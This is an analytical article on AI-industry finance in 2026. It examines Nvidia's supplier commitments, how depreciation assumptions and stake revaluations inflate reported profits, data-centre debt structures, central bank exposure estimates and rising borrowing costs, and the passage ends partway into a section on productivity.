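Nvidia's exposure to its suppliers is much larger than its guarantees to customers. secwatch.observer reports that Nvidia's commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months. The new total equals more than three years of production costs at the latest quarter's rate, or nearly seven years if sales halved. Nvidia can cancel or reschedule some of these orders.

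Neoclouds have much less protection. CoreWeave's operating profit doesn't cover its interest even while demand for its chips is strong. A neocloud whose main tenant failed would lose the rent it needs to pay its lenders. Other neoclouds would probably be looking for tenants at the same time, which would push down rents and the resale value of the chips that secure its loans.

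## How far reported profits can be trusted

Nvidia could absorb the failure of several customers because it reports such large profits. But profit depends on estimates and accounting rules as well as on sales. A cloud company has to estimate how long its chips will stay useful, and a company that owns part of an AI developer may have to count a rise in the developer's value as income. A longer estimated chip life or a higher valuation can add billions to profit without bringing in any cash.

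### Why profit can rise while cash falls

Suppose a cloud company pays $120 billion in cash for servers that bring in $45 billion a year after electricity and staff costs. Depreciation is $20 billion a year if the company spreads it over six years, or $40 billion a year over three.

| $ billion | Charged over six years | Charged over three years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cash flow in year 1 | −75 | −75 |
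| Profit in each of years 1 to 3 | 25 | 5 |
| Profit in each of years 4 to 6, if the servers keep earning | 25 | 45 |
| Total profit over six years | 150 | 150 |
| Total profit if the servers earn nothing after year 3 | 15 | 15 |

The assumed life of the servers changes when profit is reported, but not the total. If the servers become worthless after three years, the company that assumed six years will have reported $75 billion of profit by then. It must then write off the remaining $60 billion of their cost, which leaves it with the same $15 billion as the more cautious company. Until the write-off, its shareholders will have seen profits five times as high as the cautious company's.

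The effect is largest while spending is growing. If the company starts from nothing and buys $120 billion of servers every year, its total charge in the third year is $60 billion on the longer life and $120 billion on the shorter one. By the sixth year the charge is $120 billion either way. (A company whose servers really last only three years would also have to buy more of them to keep the same capacity.)

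These amounts are realistic. The four hyperscalers spent $207 billion on long-lived assets in the third quarter of 2026. If three-fifths of that went to servers, they bought about $120 billion of servers that quarter. Companies also start depreciating equipment only when it enters service, so chips waiting for a building to be finished have not yet reduced profits.

### How long companies expect servers to last

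The companies choose these lives themselves, subject to their auditors' agreement, and publish them in their annual reports. The table gives the assumptions in force at the end of 2025.

| Company | Assumed life of servers | Most recent change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | Five years for some, six for others | Cut from six to five for some servers in January 2025 |
| Microsoft | Up to six years | Raised from four in mid-2022 |
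| Alphabet | Six years | Raised from four in January 2023 |
| Meta | Five and a half years | Raised from five in January 2025 |
| Oracle | Six years | Raised from five in mid-2024 |
| CoreWeave | Six years | Raised from four in January 2023 |

Meta lengthened the estimated useful life of its servers in the same month that Amazon shortened the estimate for some of its own. Meta expected the change to reduce its 2025 depreciation by about $2.9 billion. Amazon had lengthened its estimate only a year earlier, but partly reversed that change because AI was speeding up technical change. Both companies had years of data on their own machines and still disagreed, so the useful life of a server is evidently hard to estimate.

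The companies also made most of the increases before they had much experience running large numbers of AI chips. They based them mainly on evidence from ordinary servers, which improve more slowly and run cooler than AI chips.

### Burry's claim and the replies

Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against the US housing market before 2008, attacked these assumptions in November 2025. He called understating depreciation "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". He argued that a life of two to three years was realistic because Nvidia brings out a new generation of chips every year or two. He estimated that the large cloud companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, and that by 2028 this would inflate Oracle's profits by about 27% and Meta's by about 21%. Burry had recently disclosed bets against Nvidia's shares, so he stood to gain if investors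 agreed.

The claim that companies assume overly long useful lives for their assets is serious, but "fraud" is too strong a word on this evidence, because anyone can look up those lives and recalculate the depreciation.

Nvidia and its customers replied that old chips were still in use. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, told investors that customers were still fully using A100 chips, a model from 2020. Michael Intrator, CoreWeave's chief executive, said the company had rented a batch of H100s, the next generation, to a new customer at 95% of the original price after their first contract ended. Both companies have an obvious interest in chips being seen as long-lived, and Intrator's example was only one batch, but a chip with a two-year life would not rent for that price.

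Burry answered, correctly, that a chip can be in use without being profitable. Suppose a chip costs $30,000 to buy and 50 cents an hour to operate, and runs for 8,000 hours a year. If it is depreciated over six years, its depreciation is $5,000 a year.

| Rent per hour | Left after running costs, per year | Profit after depreciation, per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $2.50 | $16,000 | $11,000 |
| $1.00 | $4,000 | −$1,000 |
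| $0.40 | −$800 | −$5,800 |

At $1.00 an hour, the owner keeps the chip running because switching it off would mean giving up $4,000, but the rent no longer covers the chip's depreciation. High utilisation therefore shows only that rents are above 50 cents. The six-year life is justified only if rent averages more than about $1.13 over all six years.

A shortage of electricity could shorten a chip's useful life even if it could still be rented out at a decent price. Newer chips do more computing per watt, so a data centre that can't get more power may earn more by replacing working chips. But data centres can also keep using old chips for easier jobs, such as running small models, as newer ones take over the hardest work.

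### What chips earned in 2026

Hyperscalers don't publish how much each generation of chips earns, so the evidence from 2026 is indirect. Most of it favours the longer useful lives for chips. Buyers who need capacity quickly, such as Anthropic in the third quarter, help keep up rents on older equipment as well as new. D'Innocenzio reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that customers were "gobbling" up capacity almost as fast as the company installed it.

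Cloud profits have also grown faster than cloud sales, even after deducting depreciation. Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026) reports that AWS made an operating profit of $17.8 billion on sales of $46.0 billion, a margin of 39%, up from about 35% a year earlier. Google Cloud's margin rose from 24% to 36%.

These margins are weak evidence about old chips, however, because the companies have bought so many new ones. A data centre full of one-year-old chips can be very profitable whether the chips will last three years or six. Rents on old chips are also likely to be highest during a shortage. How long chips stay profitable will be clearer once supply catches up with demand, which would happen sooner if demand slumped.

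CoreWeave's profit is the most sensitive to how long its equipment is assumed to last. Depreciating the equipment over five years instead of six raises depreciation by a fifth. If CoreWeave's quarterly depreciation is above about $1.0 billion, as it probably is, that increase would wipe out its quarterly operating profit of $207 million.

### How a developer's valuation becomes its investors' profit

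Suppose a cloud company pays $10 billion for a tenth of a private AI developer. A year later, new investors buy shares at a price that values the developer at $300 billion, and the cloud company still owns a tenth.

1. US accounting rules generally let the cloud company keep the stake at cost until someone buys similar shares at a different price.
2. The new investors' purchase sets such a price, so the cloud company raises the recorded value of its stake to $30 billion.
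3. It reports the $20 billion increase as non-operating income, which adds to net profit but not to operating profit.
4. It also sets aside an amount for the tax it would owe if it sold. At 23%, that leaves $15.4 billion of extra net profit.

The cloud company has sold nothing and received no cash. If a later sale values the developer at $200 billion, the cloud company reports a $10 billion loss in the same way. An investor may keep gains on convertible notes out of net profit until it converts the notes into shares. Once a developer is listed, as Anthropic has been since November, its ordinary shares have a market price, and investors generally have to revalue them every quarter.

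The same rise in valuation that caused Anthropic's $80.7 billion loss gave some of its investors gains. Treating the industry as one company would remove these gains, along with sales within the industry, because a company cannot profit by raising the valuation of its own divisions.

Microsoft owns more than a quarter of OpenAI, which gives it enough influence that accounting rules require it to report a share of OpenAI's losses instead of changes in the value of its stake. Those losses cut Microsoft's net profit by $3.1 billion in the quarter to September 2025. In the next quarter, OpenAI's restructuring added $7.6 billion to net profit.

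### Profits without the gains

Alphabet's latest results imply a tax rate of about 23% for these adjustments. It lost $8.7 billion on its shareholdings in the third quarter, and EconoTimes' *Alphabet's Cloud Revenue More Than Doubles as Net Income Falls* (2026) reports that this reduced net profit by $6.7 billion. The table applies the 23% rate to Amazon. For Nvidia, it uses the company's own adjusted net profit, which also leaves out a few small items.

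| Company and quarter in 2026 | Operating profit, $ billion | Gain or loss on stakes before tax, $ billion | Reported net profit, $ billion | Net profit without it, $ billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon, January to March | 23.9 | +16.8 | 30.3 | 17.3 |
| Amazon, April to June | 27.5 | +53.4 | 62.6 | 21.3 |
| Amazon, July to September | 28.1 | Small, if any | 20.7 | 20.7 |
| Alphabet, July to September | 40.6 | −8.7 | 26.5 | 33.2 |
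| Nvidia, to 26 April | 53.5 | +15.9 | 58.3 | 45.5 |
| Nvidia, to 26 July | 63.7 | +7.8 | 59.7 | 54.0 |
| Nvidia, to 25 October | 77.5 | About +1 | 65.3 | About 65 |

Amazon's second-quarter profit is the most distorted. Net profit was more than twice operating profit, and about two-thirds of that net profit came from non-operating income that Amazon attributes mainly to Anthropic. Sapariya, Ambhore and Savla (2026), analysts at S&P Global, warned investors to consider this when interpreting the company's unusually large earnings surprise. Net profit fell by two-thirds in the third quarter, while the underlying business barely changed.

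Alphabet had an even larger gain of $99.0 billion in the second quarter, from stakes in SpaceX, Anthropic and other companies, according to 凤凰网's *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026). SpaceX has merged with Elon Musk's xAI but is still mainly a rocket and satellite business, so the total does not measure Alphabet's gains from AI. The gain was nearly two and a half times Alphabet's operating profit in the following quarter.

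A loss on stakes in other companies can hide profit growth, just as a gain can exaggerate it. Alphabet's net profit fell by 24% in the third quarter from a year earlier, but without the investment results in both periods it rose by about 24%. Part of that rise reflects a $3.5 billion European Union fine that Alphabet reported in the year-earlier quarter. Excluding the fine as well, net profit rose by about 10%. Amazon's third-quarter net profit fell slightly because the year-earlier figure included a $9.5 billion gain on Anthropic. Without that gain, net profit would have risen by about half, partly because $4.3 billion of one-off charges had lowered the earlier figure.

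### Do gains explain Nvidia's slower profit growth?

Nvidia's operating profit rose 22% between its second and third quarters, but its net profit rose only 9%. Anyone who looked at net profit alone might think the business had slowed sharply.

Net profit grew roughly 12 percentage points less than operating profit in the third quarter, mostly because gains on Nvidia's stakes in other companies shrank. Those gains lifted net profit from $54.0 billion to $59.7 billion in the second quarter but added very little in the third. Nvidia reports third-quarter earnings of $2.70 per share, or $2.68 after its adjustments, which implies an adjusted net profit of about $65 billion. That is 20% more than the second quarter's $54.0 billion, an increase close to the growth in operating profit. The smaller gains therefore account for 10 or 11 of the 12 percentage points. Taxes and interest probably explain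 the rest, since Nvidia borrowed $25 billion in the second quarter.

The same thing had happened one quarter earlier, when operating profit rose by 19% and net profit by 2%. Excluding the gains, net profit rose by 18%. Over nine months, the gains added about $19 billion to Nvidia's net profit, or a tenth of the total.

In the second quarter, Nvidia's operations brought in $24.1 billion of cash, much less than its net profit even without the gains, mainly because customers' unpaid bills grew by $22.3 billion. These bills rose by 55% in three months while sales rose by 18%, and investors often treat such a gap as a warning that a company is offering easier terms to sell more. Nvidia gives some customers with strong credit longer to pay, which could explain the increase without casting doubt on the sales. If so, the cash should arrive over the following quarters. Nvidia also bought more inventory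 and paid more in advance to suppliers, as a fast-growing manufacturer would.

### The inquiry into Nvidia's accounting

According to Dina (2026), in *SEC examines Nvidia’s accounting as its stock suffers worst run since 2008*, the Wall Street Journal reported on 17 November 2026 that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, was conducting a civil investigation into Nvidia's accounting, including whether its disclosures had misled investors. Reuters and the New York Times then reported the investigation from their own sources, one of whom said it was at an early stage. The SEC declined to comment to Reuters.

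Nobody outside the inquiry has established which accounting issues it covers. Some reports point to Nvidia's switch in 2025 from listing sales by billing address to listing them by the country of the customer's headquarters. Singapore, where Nvidia had booked a great deal of revenue, then disappeared from the list. AFP's *Nvidia faces US accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* (2026) cautions that any link between this change and the inquiry is unclear. Listing a sale under a different country would not in itself change total revenue or profit.

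The inquiry may end without charges, and opening one is not a finding of wrongdoing. It is therefore not evidence that Nvidia's investments in its customers inflated its sales. The 14% fall in Nvidia's shares on 20 November isn't evidence of that either, because investors were reacting to the same incomplete reports, and Nvidia's chief executive had resigned that month.

### Profit and cash at the hyperscalers

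Amazon's last four quarters show how much the three measures can differ. The totals below add the quarterly results above to those for the last quarter of 2025, when Amazon made an operating profit of $25.0 billion and a net profit of about $21.2 billion.

| Amazon, October 2025 to September 2026 | $ billion |
| --- | --- |
| Operating profit | 104.5 |
| Net profit | 134.8 |
| Net profit without the 2026 gains on stakes | About 80 |
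| Cash from operations | 168.3 |
| Free cash flow | −42.4 |

Operating profit is the best of these measures for judging whether the business covers its costs, because it excludes changes in the value of stakes in other companies. Amazon's operating profit supports the optimists' view, since AWS supplied well over half of it and AWS's profit is growing faster than its sales. But operating profit includes profit from sales to developers that are spending investors' money, and it depends on how long the company assumes its servers will last.

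The effect of that second weakness can be estimated. Amazon spent about $211 billion on property and equipment over the four quarters, after subtracting incentives and proceeds from selling old equipment. If three-fifths of that bought servers, a full year's depreciation on them would be $25 billion if their cost were spread over five years, or $42 billion if it were spread over three. The $17 billion difference is 16% of operating profit, and shorter lives for servers bought in earlier years would add to it. Burry's assumption would therefore noticeably reduce Amazon's profit but not push it into a loss.

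Reported net profit is the least useful of the three for this purpose. Critics are right that rising valuations have inflated it, but a critic who cites only the fall in Alphabet's third-quarter net profit is relying on the same flawed measure to argue the opposite case.

Free cash flow doesn't depend on useful lives or valuations, and it supports the view that the companies are building more than they can pay for themselves. Amazon reported free cash flow of $11.2 billion for 2025. That fell to $1.2 billion over the twelve months to March 2026 and to minus $42.4 billion by September. Cash from operations grew by 29% over the year to September, but spending on property and equipment grew by 82%. Alphabet also spent more cash than it generated in the third quarter, D'Innocenzio reports.

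Capital expenditure as a share of revenue gives a rough idea of the strain on each company's cash. In the third quarter it was 38% at Amazon, 40% at Alphabet, 49% at Microsoft and 54% at Meta. To avoid spending more cash than it brings in, a company has to turn at least that share of its revenue into cash from operations, although some of these totals may include leased equipment that the company pays for later. Amazon's cash flow after capital expenditure turned negative even though its share was the lowest, because retailing generates much less cash per dollar of sales than the other companies' advertising and software businesses. Meta has the highest share, and its operating profit is already falling.

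A company can be profitable while its free cash flow is negative. It should spend heavily on equipment that is worth more than it costs, and Amazon could return to positive free cash flow by building less. Amazon's cash from operations equalled about 80% of what it spent on property and equipment over the four quarters, so the other 20% had to come from savings or from investors and lenders.

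## How debt pays for data centres

In 2025 Amazon's operations still generated 9% more cash than it spent on property and equipment, so its need for outside money is new. Other cloud companies have also begun to need outside money, and bond investors now supply much of it. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank of England expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque".

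In January the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, published a bulletin called *Financing the AI boom* (2026). It argued that planned investment was too large to fund from operating cash and that companies would have to borrow. At that time the risks to financial stability still looked moderate.

### How much the lenders supply

Oracle came to depend on lenders earlier than Amazon did. In the year to November 2025, its operations brought in $22.3 billion in cash, which covered 63% of the $35.5 billion it spent on long-lived assets. *Oracle's $40 Billion Financing Plan Signals Risk as Debt Costs Rise* (Ehsan, 2026) describes Oracle as still building faster than its business can pay for.

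Chicago Booth's forecast implies capital expenditure of about $760 billion in 2026 for the hyperscalers as a group. Bonds worth $305 billion would equal 40% of that. Bonds probably paid for a smaller share, because companies also use the money to repay older debt or keep it in the bank. Faisal (2026) notes in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* that the Bank of England's total also includes SpaceX.

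The US Federal Reserve (the Fed) uses a wider measure that covers all kinds of borrowers. By this measure, debt issued for advanced computing passed $680 billion by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*). It made up about 31% of non-financial companies' investment-grade borrowing, which rating agencies consider unlikely to default. The Bank of England's figure is only 8% because it counts the hyperscalers' debt alone and compares it with a worldwide total.

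| Channel | Amount | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hyperscaler bonds | Over $305 billion | Expected for all of 2026 |
| Other borrowing, including neoclouds, chip makers and data centre owners | Roughly $375 billion | The Fed's total to October minus the row above |
| Leases signed but not yet begun | Over $1 trillion | Seven large companies' future payments, mid-2026 |
| Purchase contracts and guarantees | Over $2 trillion | The same seven companies, mid-2026 |

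The second row is a rough estimate because the two central banks define AI debt differently. It includes many loans secured on chips and some private credit, but the Fed warns that private deals make total AI debt hard to measure. The last two rows list commitments that fall due over many years, so they can't be added to the money borrowed in 2026.

### Five ways to borrow

The simplest way to borrow for a data centre is to sell bonds, which the whole company promises to repay. Oracle sold $10 billion of them in November 2026. 金融界's *甲骨文(ORCL.US)重返债市！拟发100亿美元债券，为AI基建“补血* (2026) reports that the money could go to capital expenditure, older debts, acquisitions or dividends. OpenAI accounted for more than half of Oracle's backlog in the spring. If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle would still owe its bondholders in full and would have to repay them from its database and software business. Oracle's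 shareholders would lose first, and its bondholders would lose only if Oracle defaulted or they had to sell their bonds at a lower price.

S&P was expected to rate the bonds BBB−, the lowest investment-grade rating. Many funds aren't allowed to hold anything below that, so some bondholders might have to sell if the bonds were downgraded.

Meta used a separate company for Hyperion, its data centre in Louisiana. The deal, from October 2025, works like this:

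1. Meta and funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital set up a joint venture to own the site. Blue Owl's funds took 80% and Meta took 20%.
2. A company on Blue Owl's side raised about $27 billion from bond investors, at 6.58%.
3. The venture builds the data centre and leases it to Meta, initially for four years, with options to extend.
4. Meta's rent pays the interest and gradually repays the bonds, which run until 2049.
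5. If Meta leaves during the first 16 years and the site has lost too much value, Meta pays the venture part of the difference, up to a cap.

The debt stays off Meta's balance sheet. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* that US accounting rules don't require a tenant to record a lease until it can use the asset. This arrangement costs Meta more than ordinary borrowing. In the same month, it sold ordinary 20-year bonds at 5.50%, 1.08 percentage points below the Hyperion rate. On $27 billion, the difference is about $290 million a year, although the longer life of the Hyperion bonds explains a little of it. In return, Meta can leave a data centre it no longer wants.

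Suppose Meta leaves when the bondholders are still owed $20 billion and the site is worth $12 billion. If the guarantee pays $5 billion, the bondholders are $3 billion short and the venture's owners lose everything they put in.

Neoclouds often borrow against their chips. In July 2025 a CoreWeave subsidiary arranged a loan of up to $2.6 billion to buy equipment for its contract with OpenAI. The interest rate floats at 4 percentage points above a benchmark overnight rate, and was about 8.3% at the time. The equipment and the income from the contract secure the loan. If OpenAI stopped paying, the lenders could seize the chips and rent or sell them. CoreWeave would lose its own investment first, and the lenders would lose any debt that the proceeds from the chips didn't cover.

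Private credit means loans that investment funds and insurers make outside banks and the public bond market. It overlaps with the other channels because the term describes the lender rather than the collateral. An example is Apollo and Blackstone's $35 billion vehicle, which leases chips to Anthropic. Because Broadcom has promised to cover any shortfall, the lenders depend on Broadcom's ability to pay at least as much as on Anthropic's.

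Supplier guarantees such as Broadcom's can also cover a building's rent, as Nvidia's do in Ohio. The Fed describes another form, in which a chip maker guarantees the resale value of chips that a borrower has pledged as collateral. Suppose the maker guarantees that a $30,000 chip will sell for at least $12,000 after three years. If the market price is then $7,000 and the lender has to sell, the maker pays the $5,000 difference.

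| Deal | Who must keep paying | Who loses first if they stop | Who loses next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oracle bonds, $10 billion | OpenAI and Oracle's other customers | Oracle's shareholders | Bondholders, if Oracle defaults |
| Hyperion, $27 billion | Meta | Meta under its guarantee, then the venture's owners | Bondholders |
| CoreWeave chip loan, $2.6 billion | OpenAI | CoreWeave | Lenders |
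| Apollo and Blackstone vehicle, $35 billion | Anthropic | Broadcom, if selling the chips doesn't repay the debt | Lenders, if Broadcom can't pay |
| Ohio data centre, guarantees up to $105 billion | OpenAI | Nvidia, up to the cap | The site's owner and its lenders |

In most of these deals, a large and profitable technology company stands between the tenant and the lenders. The loans are therefore safer than the tenants' finances suggest. But the technology companies carry more risk than their accounts show, and the Fed draws the same conclusion, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026).

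### Three trillion dollars or four

Central banks have tried to add up these promises, with totals that look inconsistent until one sees what each includes.

| Central bank | Companies | Estimate | Includes debt already on the books? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Federal Reserve | Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle | Over $3 trillion | No. They have over $800 billion of that as well |
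| European Central Bank (ECB) | The same seven and Anthropic | Over $4 trillion | No |
| Bank of England | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, SpaceX | Just over $4 trillion | Yes |

The Bank of England's total combines debt with leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). The gap between the Fed's and the ECB's figures may come largely from Anthropic, whose compute commitments amount to hundreds of billions of dollars.

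Michael Barr, a Fed governor, calls the $3 trillion a "potential maximum nominal value". It is not a forecast of losses, and neither are the other totals. Part of the $3 trillion is guarantees that may never cost anything. The rest overstates the burden because the Fed has not discounted payments that are years away. For example, $1 trillion of rent paid in equal yearly amounts over 15 years is worth about $650 billion today at a 6% discount rate.

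The ECB's total may also include some double counting, for example if Google leases a building to provide computing that Anthropic has promised to rent.

Most of what hyperscalers have promised to pay does not appear in their recorded debt. In EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026), Barr points out that these commitments have grown faster than recorded debt. The ECB calls them "debt-like in economic terms". If AI earnings disappoint, it expects the debt to appear on balance sheets gradually and the companies' credit ratings to suffer.

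### Is the debt cheap?

People who think financing drives the boom often say that cheap borrowing made it possible. Borrowing could fairly be called cheap in late 2025. The Fed cut its policy rate three times between September and December, to a range of 3.5% to 3.75%. The Bank of England cut its rate to 3.75%, and the ECB's deposit rate was 2%.

Interest rates have risen in late 2026. Rising energy prices have pushed up inflation, and the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) reports that major central banks are tightening and that investors expect further increases. US rates rose late in the summer. The Bank of England raised its rate in the autumn, and CFi.CN's *英国央行警示AI借贷激增加剧全球金融风险* (2026) reported that markets saw an 80% chance of another rise in December. Government bond yields in several advanced economies are close to their highest in two decades.

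A company borrows at the government's yield plus a credit spread, the extra return lenders demand for the risk of default. Weaker borrowers pay a larger spread.

| Borrower | Debt | Date | Interest rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | Bonds due 2045 | October 2025 | 5.50% |
| Oracle | Bonds due 2045 | September 2025 | 5.875% |
| Hyperion | Bonds due 2049 | October 2025 | 6.58% |
| CoreWeave | Notes due 2031, without collateral | July 2025 | 9.00% |
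| Oracle | Six sets of notes due 2029 to 2046 | November 2026 | 7.000% to 8.650% |

The final row comes from 金融界's *甲骨文完成100亿美元票据定价 票面利率7.000%至8.650%* (2026). In the autumn of 2025, lenders charged Oracle only about 0.4 percentage points more than Meta to borrow for 20 years. A year later, Oracle was still rated investment grade but paid nearly as high an interest rate as CoreWeave had paid on debt rated well below that.

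Assuming that the 8.65% applies to the longest notes, Oracle's 20-year rate rose by almost 2.8 points. In September 2025 the US government paid about 4.7% to borrow for 20 years, and Oracle paid about 1.2 points more. In November 2026 Oracle's banks first offered the longest notes at about 3.6 points above government bonds, which implies a government yield of roughly 5.05%. On those figures, the rise in general interest rates added about 0.4 points to Oracle's rate, and lenders' view of Oracle added about 2.4. Banks often narrow the spread before the final sale. If they did so here, general interest rates would account for more of the increase, but Oracle's own risk would still account for most of it.

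Lenders have not become more wary of companies in general. *美联储重磅报告* (樊志菁, 2026) reports the Fed's finding that average spreads on investment-grade bonds had barely changed since its previous report. Spreads on riskier bonds had widened slightly, and both remained below their long-run medians. The ECB, however, finds that spreads on hyperscalers' bonds have widened relative to other corporate bonds. So by late 2026 debt had become somewhat more expensive for everybody and much more expensive for AI borrowers whose ability to repay was in doubt.

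The Bank of England thinks AI companies' demand for capital could be contributing to higher real interest rates (rates after inflation) worldwide. If so, the data-centre boom is making borrowing slightly more expensive for governments and households, as well as for the AI companies themselves.

### What hurts more than a higher rate

Interest is a small part of what a data centre costs, even at Oracle's 8.65%. Suppose a company borrows $10 billion to buy equipment that it writes off over five years.

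| Yearly cost, $ million | At 6% | At 8.65% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interest | 600 | 865 |
| Depreciation | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Total | 2,600 | 2,865 |

The higher interest rate adds $265 million a year, or 10%. If the equipment lasted four years instead of the assumed five, depreciation would rise by $500 million a year, nearly twice as much as the added interest.

A borrower with thin margins has less room to absorb higher interest rates. CoreWeave's net interest expense is about $3.4 billion a year. If its average rate is 10%, it owes about $34 billion, and another 2.65 percentage points on all that debt would cost $900 million a year, slightly more than its latest quarterly operating profit, annualised. The increase would be gradual, because only floating-rate and new loans would become more expensive.

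The other terms of a loan can matter more than its interest rate. Suppose the borrower repays the $10 billion in equal yearly instalments that include interest.

| Loan | Yearly payment | Cash the company must find at the start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $10 billion, 5 years, 6% | $2.37 billion | None |
| $10 billion, 5 years, 8.65% | $2.55 billion | None |
| $10 billion, 3 years, 6% | $3.74 billion | None |
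| $7 billion, 5 years, 6% | $1.66 billion | $3 billion |

If the equipment brings in $2.6 billion a year after running costs, the company can afford the loan at either interest rate, but not the three-year loan, even at 6%. The smaller loan is easy to repay, but only a company with $3 billion to spare can take it.

Nervous lenders often change these terms, or refuse to lend, before they raise the rate very far. Joseph Stiglitz and Andrew Weiss gave the classic explanation in 1981. A very high rate drives away careful borrowers and attracts those who don't expect to repay, so beyond a certain point the lender earns more by turning borrowers down. For the weaker AI companies, whether they can borrow therefore probably matters more than the rate they pay. Oracle still got its $10 billion in November, though it paid a great deal for it.

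### Can the lenders leave?

Slok (2026), an economist at Apollo, argues that this boom has more stable financing than earlier ones. Depositors can withdraw their money from banks overnight, whereas pension funds and insurers have obligations decades away and can wait. A data centre with a useful life of 20 years therefore suits a lender with a 20-year horizon. This is a good argument that a sudden run is unlikely, although Apollo arranges such loans. It applies much better to the buildings than to the chips, which nobody in the industry expects to last 20 years. Patient lenders can also stop making new loans, which would be enough to halt construction.

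Some lenders are less patient. According to the Fed, life insurers hold some of the riskier slices of data centre debt, but so do high-yield bond funds and business development companies (BDCs), which are investment companies that lend to smaller businesses. 樊志菁 reports that investors in BDCs were taking out more than they put in and that funds were limiting withdrawals. A fund with these outflows has little to lend to a neocloud, whatever its managers think of AI.

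Some investors have also borrowed the money they invest. Tobias Adrian of the IMF named this as his main worry, saying "there's leverage by the borrowers and there's leverage by the investors" (quoted in ChannelNews' *AI boom sparks warning from top economists as financial risks mount*). Suppose a data centre worth $100 million has an $80 million loan, and a fund buys the remaining $20 million stake with $10 million of its own and $10 million it borrowed. If the data centre loses 10% of its value, the fund loses its entire $10 million, and it may have to sell other assets long before that.

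The largest US banks also have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data centre developers, private credit vehicles and utilities, although much of that would exist without AI. The Fed still considers the banking system sound. The ECB was concerned in May that private credit could pass losses on AI to euro-area institutions if the expected cash didn't arrive, according to Asia Business Daily's *ECB*.

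### A test of whether credit drives sales

If easy credit is sustaining AI sales, tighter credit should first reduce orders from heavily indebted buyers, while companies that can pay from their own cash should order about as much as before. If real customer demand is sustaining sales, indebted buyers may pay more to borrow, but someone will still buy the chips.

The rise in interest rates in 2026 comes fairly close to a natural experiment, because rates rose mainly for reasons unrelated to AI, such as energy prices. The wider spreads on AI companies' debt are less useful as evidence, because lenders may have raised them in expectation of a fall in AI sales. If so, the spreads would be a result of the expected fall rather than a cause of it.

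A fall in orders could still have other explanations, and each should leave a different pattern.

| Cause | Orders from neoclouds | Orders from hyperscalers | Rents on existing chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credit tightens | Fall sharply | Hold up | Hold up or rise, as less new capacity arrives |
| Customers want less AI | Fall | Fall | Fall |
| Local opposition delays construction | Slow down | Slow down | Rise |

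If the bond market had closed completely over the past year, Amazon's cash would still have covered four-fifths of its spending, so it might have cut its orders by up to a fifth. A neocloud that relies on loans for nearly everything it buys would have had to stop ordering.

So far, prices in the credit market fit the first row and orders do not. On 5 November 2026 the spread on CoreWeave's five-year credit default swaps reached a record high, according to The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). These swaps are insurance against a borrower's default. If the spread were 8 percentage points, insuring $10 million of debt would cost $800,000 a year. A rough estimate of the yearly chance of default is

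spread / (1 − share of the debt that lenders expect to recover)

If lenders recover 40% of what they are owed in a default, a spread of 8 percentage points implies about a 13% chance of default each year. The true chance would be somewhat lower, because the sellers of default insurance also charge for taking the risk.

Investors made the same distinction between strong and weak borrowers that day. CoreWeave's shares fell by 12% and those of Nebius, another neocloud, by 15%, while Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft lost 2% to 2.5%. But this was two days after the US midterm elections, and investors feared that the Democrats' victory would slow data centre construction. UBS analysts thought that pauses could put about 30% of the US capacity expected in 2028 at risk. The falls therefore reflect concerns about politics as well as credit, and shares in indebted companies tend to move more on any bad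 news.

This split does not appear in orders. Neoclouds are the buyers most exposed to higher rates, but in Nvidia's quarter to 25 October, the customer group that includes them was still increasing its purchases much faster than the hyperscalers were. Oracle also announced a new capital spending plan days before it borrowed at up to 8.65%.

This is weaker evidence than it first appears against the simple claim that cheap debt explains the sales. Buyers ordered many of those chips months earlier, when credit was easier, and the quarter ended 11 days before CoreWeave's spread hit its record. Nvidia has also been investing in neoclouds and promising to rent their spare capacity. If its support replaces funding that other lenders withdraw, orders can hold up even though they depend entirely on outside money.

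There is even less evidence of cancelled projects. The UBS figure is for possible pauses caused by local opposition. Bloomberg News reported that Microsoft was tightening its oversight of some data centre projects run by Nebius, IREN and Nscale, which is much less serious than cancelling them. It would matter if Microsoft went further, because a contract with Microsoft is the best thing a neocloud can show a lender.

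Nvidia's results for the quarter to January 2027 will be the first to cover a full quarter of expensive credit. Data centre customers other than hyperscalers accounted for 41% of Nvidia's revenue in the latest quarter. Some of them are ordinary companies with plenty of cash, so a credit squeeze on neoclouds alone would put less than 41% of revenue at risk. If sales to these non-hyperscaler customers fall while hyperscalers keep buying and rents on older chips hold steady, expensive credit will be the most likely cause.

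## Whether the firms and workers who use AI produce more

Most businesses will keep paying for AI only if they gain from it, regardless of who finances the chips. Experiments have found gains on many tasks, sometimes large ones, but surveys and payroll records up to early 2026 show little change in sales per worker or workers' earnings.

### What a sale shows about the buyer

Suppose an AI developer earns $100,000 in each of four cases.

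| What happens | Buyers' gain after paying | Other people's gain or loss | Extra output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A trial fails | −$100,000 | 0 | None |
| Two rivals buy AI to keep up with each other | −$100,000 between them | 0 | None |
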